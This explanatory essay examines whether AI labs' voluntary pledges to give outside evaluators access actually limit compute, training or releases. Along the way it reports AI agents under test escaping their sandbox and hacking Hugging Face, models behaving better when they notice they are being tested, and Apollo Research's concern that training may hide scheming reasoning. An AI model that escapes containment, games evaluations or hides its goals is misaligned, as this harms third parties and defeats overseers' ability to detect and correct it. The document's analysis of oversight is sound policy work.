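# Do AI labs' voluntary pledges of access for outside evaluators limit compute, training runs or release dates?

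## What an access pledge is, and what would make it a constraint

An access pledge is a company's voluntary promise to let outsiders examine its AI models, records or staff. The leading AI companies have made such promises repeatedly since 2023, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further, promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". A slowdown commitment is a promise to delay, limit or stop the training or release of a model, either outright or on a stated condition. A company can fully keep an access pledge without changing any dates or using fewer chips. The two are easily confused because both are called safety measures and both burden the company. Whether outside scrutiny changes a company's plans depends on details that access pledges often leave open.

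### How a model gets made, and who looks in

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. This stage usually uses the most compute, meaning work done by specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning (RL) runs, which reward it for succeeding at tasks. Engineers save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints. When something goes wrong, they may return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the faulty task and continue from there. Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff start to use the model in their work, often before the public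 hears of it. Public release comes last, usually with a system card, in which the company reports on the model and its safety tests.

Five organisations do much of the outside examining:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own and hides them from its developers.
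- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI agents and the quality of other people's tests.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and works on methods for measuring and evaluating AI.

No law requires a company to give outside evaluators access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. METR, for example, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to do so.

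Most outside testing has happened late, in the days or weeks between a model's completion and its launch (pre-deployment testing). UK AISI has described a more sophisticated schedule, with tests whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, after a large update to a released model, and when outside research makes an old model more capable. A good reason to start testing before release is that even an unreleased model can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

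### Four kinds of access

Researchers usually sort access by how far an outsider can see into the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers) from white-box access to the full system, and adds "outside-the-box" access to contextual information. A simpler division, by what the outsider gets, is more useful for reading company promises.

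The least a company can offer evaluators is use of the finished model, and this does reveal flaws. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team combined them with a method for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product but tried to break into it only after its release.

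Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters, called classifiers, to screen inputs and outputs. Testing with these safeguards on shows how well they hold but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past them, so evaluators ask for access with the safeguards off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to provide it, which are to disable the classifiers or to supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. The paper also notes the risk that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for a cyberattack.

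Access to checkpoints and training records could help outsiders find problems that a finished model no longer shows. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In July it extended the argument in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Halfway through post-training, a model might reason openly about gaming its own training. Further training might teach it to stop showing such reasoning without removing the goal behind it, so the finished model would show no sign of the problem. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and tasks, and review the log of what the developer saw and how it responded. Outsiders could use the log to check whether the developer repeatedly responded to bad reasoning by training on better-looking examples, which may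 teach the model to word its thoughts well. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to catch mid-run, and it has an interest in the proposal because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. The proposal covers only post-training and leaves out pretraining, which usually uses most of the compute.

The most extensive form of access is to embed an evaluator, who works inside the company over a period of time, can question staff and can examine operations as well as models. METR describes the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and figures on how the company allocates its compute. There is still dispute over what "employee-like" access obliges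 Anthropic or OpenAI to provide.

### What a pledge might limit

A pledge could limit a company's compute (how many chips it uses, and for what), its training runs (whether a run starts, how large it grows and whether it continues after a warning sign) or the timing of its releases. Limiting one does not necessarily limit the others. A company that delays a launch can keep using the model internally and move its chips to the successor, so a late launch is weak evidence of slower development. Similarly, a paused run is weak evidence of less compute, because the company can give the same chips to another run.

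Access by itself does not limit compute, training runs or release dates. An auditor who can read a company's compute records could check whether it stays under a ceiling, but someone has to set the ceiling first. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, says the purposes of outside assessment are to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise, and does not include delay among them.

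An access pledge becomes a direct limit when it is tied to a gate, a rule that forbids the next step (a training run, internal use or release) until a stated condition holds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's in-house rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contained gates. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model with "High" capability, enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to such harm, also needs them during development. The rule for High can therefore delay a release, and the rule for Critical can in principle delay training.

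Neither gate gives an outsider control over the decision. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company also kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Management can take an evaluator's bad finding into account and still go ahead.

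Rules of this type are what Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls if-then commitments, which require certain protections to be in place if a model shows a certain capability. He grants that companies often write them vaguely and mark them as preliminary, and defends this as a way to learn by revision, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. That seems a fair defence of a first draft, but it is less convincing for a rule meant to stop a company from proceeding. Outsiders cannot tell when a vague condition should have stopped the company, and if management can revise the rule quickly, it can do so as soon as the rule becomes inconvenient.

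Even without a gate, access can slow a company down by accident, most simply because testing takes time. Tests of the final model are on what Apollo calls the critical path, so they delay the release if the company waits for the results. Apollo recommends reviews of training runs partly because they can happen during training and so, it expects, would not delay a launch. This is a sensible way to persuade companies, but it means that this deeper form of access is less likely to slow a release than the shallower tests of the final model.

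Access can also constrain a lab through publicity. A damaging report can make a launch embarrassing or give customers and legislators second thoughts, but only if the evaluator is free to publish it in time. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies typically grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

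Legal exposure works more slowly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of secure and closely monitored testing, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. These are allegations, and they concern promises about safeguards rather than access, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised outside scrutiny and then withheld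 it.

### Five questions to put to a pledge

Most of what separates a binding promise from a courtesy comes out in the answers to five questions.

1. What must the company show? The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely because the Code does not specify what that means.
2. When must it show it? An evaluator who arrives before a training run could in theory affect the run. One who arrives afterwards can affect only what the company does with the result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test.
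3. For how long? The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI before one launch of 2026 and got four.
4. Who decides after a bad finding? It may be the evaluator, the company's board, its management or nobody in particular.
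5. What happens if the company breaks its word? A contract might provide a remedy, and a regulator might take an interest. Otherwise the evaluator can complain or walk away, and walking away costs it the access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### An invented example: six weeks needed, three received

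Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June and gives the finished version to an outside evaluator on 11 May. The evaluator needs six weeks, until 22 June, but has three before the release.

If the company promised only access, it has kept its word, and the pledge does not delay the model's release on 1 June. The evaluator reports on the tests it managed to finish, perhaps with a paragraph about the ones it did not.

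Now suppose the company had guaranteed six weeks of testing before release. With a start on 11 May, it cannot launch before 22 June without breaking the promise, so the launch slips by three weeks. The company could have avoided even that by handing over a nearly finished model on 20 April. Charnock and colleagues point out the catch in early testing: the model may change so much before launch that the evaluator has tested something rather different from what the public gets. And once the six weeks are up the company may release the model whatever the evaluator found. (A guarantee of three weeks would have had no effect at all, because the original plan already allowed for three.)

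If release requires the evaluator's approval, the launch date depends on what the evaluator finds as well as when it finishes. A clean result on 22 June means a launch on 22 June. But suppose the evaluator reports a serious fault that day, the company takes four weeks to repair it and the evaluator takes two more to check the repair. The launch then moves to 3 August, nine weeks late, and if the company can't repair the fault, there is no launch date. Such a rule also puts the evaluator under great pressure, because it can hold up the company's revenue and may need the same company's goodwill to get its next piece of work.

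Even then, the limit applies only to release. During the nine weeks, the company's engineers can use the model, and the chips that would have served customers can be used to train its successor. To prevent that, the company would need an earlier gate, before internal deployment or before the next training run.

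## Promises made to governments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies had made access pledges to governments long before Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders "employee-like" access. Six arrangements made between July 2023 and September 2026 provide for outside testing or auditing of frontier models. None of the published texts requires a company to wait for an outsider's approval before releasing a model. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in some circumstances, which is the only promise in the six arrangements that could stop a training run.

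The table gives each arrangement's answers to the five questions.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | When | For how long | Who decides after a bad finding | If a company breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Models to attack, for experts the company picks | Around major public releases | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Frontier models to evaluate, with governments overseeing | Before and after deployment | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |
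| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No set access; the company considers outside results "as appropriate" | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | Not stated | The company | Nothing stated; it must explain changes of approach publicly |
| US institute's agreements, from August 2024 | Major new models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Not announced | The company | No legal remedy under the 2024 memoranda |
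| Framework under the June 2026 executive order | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Before release | Up to 30 days | Not published | The order rules out compulsory licensing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Evidence of whether the company's controls work | Not stated | Not stated | A committee of the company's board | Nothing stated |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The first concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails and what harm it could cause. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertake to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for problems such as misuse, harm to society and threats to national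 security. They promised a detailed testing regime, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases of new models within the document's scope.

The companies also agreed to pay particular attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack and cyberdefence; what a model can do with tools, including control of physical systems; whether a model can copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. This was a good list for 2023, and the items on cyberattack and tools match fairly well what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later.

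Each company designs its own outside testing, picks its own experts and decides how long they get. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A company could keep its promise on outside testing by hiring three chemists for a week before a launch, then launching regardless of what they reported.

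The administration goes further in its introduction to the document, where it assigns companies a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public can use it. That duty would restrict releases if a company had promised it, but the eight numbered commitments contain no such rule. The companies do promise to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, including the results of adversarial testing, although they may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. They set no date for these reports, so a company can launch a model before the public sees a bad result.

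The scope clause is also ambiguous. The commitments cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then has been in scope. But if the frontier moves as new models come out, a model is in scope only when it beats everything that any company has released, so a company in third place could keep releasing flagship models without having to test them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which a second group of companies including Nvidia signed that September, used a better standard, comparing each new model with the signatory's own best. The July testing commitment applied only to public releases, so it didn't cover models that a company kept for internal use.

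The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Three years later, the US government was collecting voluntary promises on the same subject, which the administration presumably had not expected.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the grades are based on public disclosures, a zero may mean that a company has poor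 security or that it has good security but doesn't disclose it. Similarly, a high score for red-teaming shows that a company described its outside testing, but is little evidence of whether the testers had enough time or changed anyone's plans.

### Bletchley, and a British institute in need of models

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On its last day, ten governments, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions agreed a statement on testing, which the British government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

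A British government press release (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing", but the statement itself is weaker. Its participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The passage on outside testing is about governments, which "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". These tests should take place before and after deployment. Developers accept a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, but they do not promise to give anyone access to their models.

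Under the statement, each government is responsible for evaluating models "developed within their countries". The statement adds that this does not affect the responsibilities of governments where companies deploy the models, but that reservation gives nobody a right to test. Most of the leading companies are American, so Britain had founded an institute to test frontier models on the basis of a text that gave it, at best, a weak claim to test most of them. The institute's first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due out in 2024.

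Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute still lacked pre-release access to some of the leading companies' models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was hard to implement. His complaint has some merit, because a company has to give outsiders secure access to a valuable unreleased product, often while its engineers are still changing it. But the companies knew about these difficulties when they endorsed testing before deployment, and the Bletchley statement contained no procedure, timetable or minimum period that might have forced them to solve the problem.

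Access improved, and the institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, though it had less than a week to do so. The Bletchley text had not changed, but the companies had become more willing or better organised. The early failures suggest that a company could fall short of the institute's expectations without any formal consequence.

### Two kinds of promise in one document

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the most interesting of these texts because they include promises about both outside evaluation and stopping. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included signatories from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China as well as the United States.

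*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses. In Clause I, companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or home governments.

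The clause on outside evaluations in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments promises very little access. It says a company should consider evaluators' results if it finds that appropriate, but the evaluators must already have obtained the model to produce them. The signatories commit more plainly to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, repeating the White House language of 2023. Clause VIII asks each company to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its own rules, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

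Clause IV is a slowdown commitment. Companies must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and may continue to develop and deploy the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme," they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. This condition makes the clause a gate in the full sense, and the word "develop" extends it to training. The White House commitments of 2023 did not mention stopping training.

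In its press release, the UK government highlighted a promise by leading companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. That paraphrase is fair, but it omits who decides whether the mitigation is sufficient.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and tests during training suggest that its new model reaches it. The company adds filters, retests, concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and continues. An outside evaluator then reports that the filters are easy to bypass. The company should consider this finding, as appropriate, under clause I, but clause IV requires it to stop only if the company itself assesses that the risk is still too high. It can therefore read the report, disagree and continue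 without breaking either clause.

The two promises would have been much stronger if they had been linked, so that an independent evaluator's result could decide whether a threshold had been crossed and feed directly into a decision to stop. The text does not link them, although it says that thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, and that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company can follow both recommendations and still be the only party whose assessment counts.

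A company can also move its threshold. The signatories noted that the science was changing and that their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they would publish an update with reasons. A provision like this is sensible, because nobody in 2024 knew where to set the thresholds, and a rule that nobody could correct might itself do harm. But a company close to its threshold has the strongest incentive to conclude that the threshold is wrong, and it only has to explain the change.

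The signatories made one promise that outsiders could check easily, which was that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published frameworks. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named eleven companies with frameworks and marked xAI's as a draft. It listed seven signatories without a framework (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) and recorded that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Nvidia had published its framework by December.

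A sizeable minority of companies missed a deadline that only required them to publish a document, and none of them seems to have faced consequences. The leading American labs were not among those that missed it. METR's count shows which companies published a framework, but not whether a threshold in one has ever delayed or stopped a model. That depends more on the companies' own rules than on anything they signed in Seoul.

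### Testing agreements with Washington

The US government instead made agreements with individual companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each sets up a framework for the institute's "access to major new models" "prior to and following their public release".

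This is a considerable improvement on Bletchley and Seoul because it names who gets access, to what, and roughly when. The institute would also give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. But the announcement sets no minimum number of days, so a company that delivered a model the evening before its release would still have provided access "prior to" release. It also leaves "major" undefined and includes no right to delay a launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

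The agreements continued in altered form after the change of administration in January 2025. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments.

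Outsiders have received more under these agreements than under any of the summit texts. The agreements seem to have worked because both sides gained something. CAISI gets an early view of what American models can do and, as NIST put it, of "the state of international AI competition". The companies get expert testing on national security questions and goodwill in Washington.

The figure of 40 combines tests done before and after release, without a breakdown. NIST does not say how long the tests took or why some of the tested models remained unreleased, so the figure cannot be used to tell whether CAISI delayed any launches. The stated purpose is to drive "voluntary product improvements". A company may well lose a few days repairing a fault that CAISI has found, but the repair is voluntary.

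In October 2026 the centre, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped to write ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists among the recommended steps shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The containment step sets a condition for resuming training and testing, but the practices are voluntary and do not let an outside body decide when work resumes.

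### Thirty days, in a framework nobody has published

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was the first in the series to specify a number of days. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government early access to new models. It also set up classified benchmarks for cyber capability, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the National Security Agency is responsible for.

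The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for "a potential government access period of up to 30 days". A month is long for outside testing, but 30 days is the maximum, so a two-day review would also fit. The access period would delay a launch only if the company's own final tests would have finished sooner.

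The order explicitly prohibits any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models (The Washington Times, 2026). The same report mentions accounts that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had opposed a draft of the order, and that OpenAI had supported it. If those accounts are right, some of the people whose launches were at stake thought that even a voluntary review might harm their interests.

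The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April together amount to a de facto licensing regime, although no single step creates one, and says that experts across the political spectrum share this description. The argument has some force, because companies that want federal contracts and favourable treatment from an administration may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, and a 30-day window that everyone feels obliged to observe works much like a compulsory one. But officials can change or drop informal pressure at any time. Stronger evidence that the scheme works as a licence would be a launch delayed because the government was not ready or not satisfied.

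Outsiders cannot easily check whether the White House framework for testing AI models limits compute, training runs or release dates, because they cannot read it. Officials finished it by the deadline of 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed them, and that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. It added that companies the White House had not invited might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. The administration reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not release it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House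 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There may be good reasons to classify the benchmarks, since adversaries would want to know what the NSA considers dangerous. It is less clear why the length of the review, the conditions for joining and the consequences of a bad result need the same protection. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what a company agreed to do or whether it has done it.

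### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in Infosecurity Magazine, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

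The accord has four layers. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) "during training and deployment", and that keep them from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

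The accord's auditor examines the company's safety controls rather than the model itself, much as a financial auditor examines whether a firm's procedures for approving payments work. That could be very useful after a summer in which several companies discovered that their test environments leaked. It also gives outsiders a reason to look at training, which pre-deployment testing seldom does. But the auditor judges the controls against the company's own intentions, so modest controls that work as designed would pass and ambitious ones that sometimes fail would not. The auditor has no mandate to judge whether the model is safe enough to train further or to release.

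The board committee is the first body in these texts with a stated duty to act on an outsider's bad finding. However, the accord sets no deadline for the remedy and does not require the company to stop training or delay a launch in the meantime. A committee could do either on its own authority, as boards generally can.

Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors an obvious reason to be agreeable. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the text does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, and that it leaves standards to regular meetings between the companies. Results are therefore hard to compare, since two companies could both report a clean audit after quite different examinations.

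The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Its signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they commit to the controls regardless. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump did not present the accord as a way to slow AI development. He vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, and the Saturday before, he had said that the United States would not be putting on brakes.

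Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant positive step. Press reports had named two company leaders, Zuckerberg and Musk, as opponents of the June order. They may have changed their minds after the summer's incidents, but the accord was also easier to accept. The June framework could take up to 30 days of a launch schedule, while the accord's audits can run alongside ordinary work.

More detail followed on 3 December, when administration officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies promised that by 31 December 2026 they would set up an internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. They also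 committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

For Google, Meta and xAI, these dates are the most concrete follow-up to their signatures. OpenAI had already claimed in November that its contracts with outside evaluators honoured the accord. The December milestones make it easier to identify a company that does nothing, because a company without an auditor by 31 December has missed the first one. But a company can meet that milestone by signing a contract, well before the auditor has examined anything, and there is no agreed date for completing an audit or publishing a result. None of the milestones affects how much compute a company may use or when it may launch its next model.

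### Rules a company cannot decline

A few governments have gone beyond requesting voluntary commitments. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to limit a general-purpose model's release by restricting its access to the EU market, whether or not the company agrees. This power also gives companies a reason to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which is an accepted way to show the Commission that they meet their legal duties. Without it, the Code's 20 business days for outside evaluations would be only a recommendation. The power covers only the EU market, so a company that lost access could still train the model and use it internally in the United States.

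Illinois will require audits from 2028. This makes the accord's third layer a legal duty for the companies the law covers, so they will no longer be able to quietly let the auditor's contract lapse. But the duty is only to give auditors access. Unless a law also forbids the company from proceeding after a bad report, the launch decision remains the company's, as it was under the voluntary texts.

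## Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators

Anthropic made its most far-reaching access pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

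When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now favours slowing down because current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying this behaviour could greatly reduce the risk.

### Three steps, one commitment

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

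1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
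3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. The limits on progress are in the second step, which Amodei only proposed. He named no rate, ceiling or date that Anthropic would observe by itself in the meantime. He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

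Under this plan, outside evaluators get access so that they can verify later promises about pace. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor agree that neither will start a larger training run until it has finished safety tests on its current model. Each could gain by secretly starting early, and each would suspect the other of doing so. An evaluator inside each company who can see what its chips are running could reassure both. This is a good argument for arranging access first, since a limit that nobody can check may not last long between competitors. Until somebody sets a limit, though, the evaluators can only check Anthropic against its existing rules.

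Amodei also had a more immediate reason. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but, as he says in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices can notice what the company left out.

Other company leaders endorsed the essay, but not all of them made a commitment. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the evaluator pledge. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes as backing the argument without outlining a policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step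 Plan*. He did not say that xAI would do so. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports a commitment only from Altman. Google and xAI signed the White House accord later that month, promising to work with an outside auditor, but they did not promise to give one an employee's access.

The second and third steps soon met opposition. Alberto notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Without those steps, the plan consists only of the access pledge.

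### What the evaluators may do

Amodei tasked the evaluators with verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of both finished models and the training processes behind them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* includes his statement that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company's claims about training, deployment and safeguards are true.

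According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. This access goes well beyond testing a finished model for a few days before launch, and it would allow the mid-training checks that Apollo Research recommends.

None of these jobs includes the power to stop a training run or postpone a release. Anthropic said it would continue to train and release frontier models while working with the evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It also said that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. That position is defensible, because a company that needed an evaluator's approval could blame the evaluator when something went wrong. But it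 leaves decisions about training and release to Anthropic, which earns money from the models.

Amodei comes closest to making companies wait for evaluators' approval when he says that evaluators should "confirm" that companies have taken adequate time. But that statement includes no consequence if evaluators refuse to confirm this, and neither do Anthropic's published arrangements with them.

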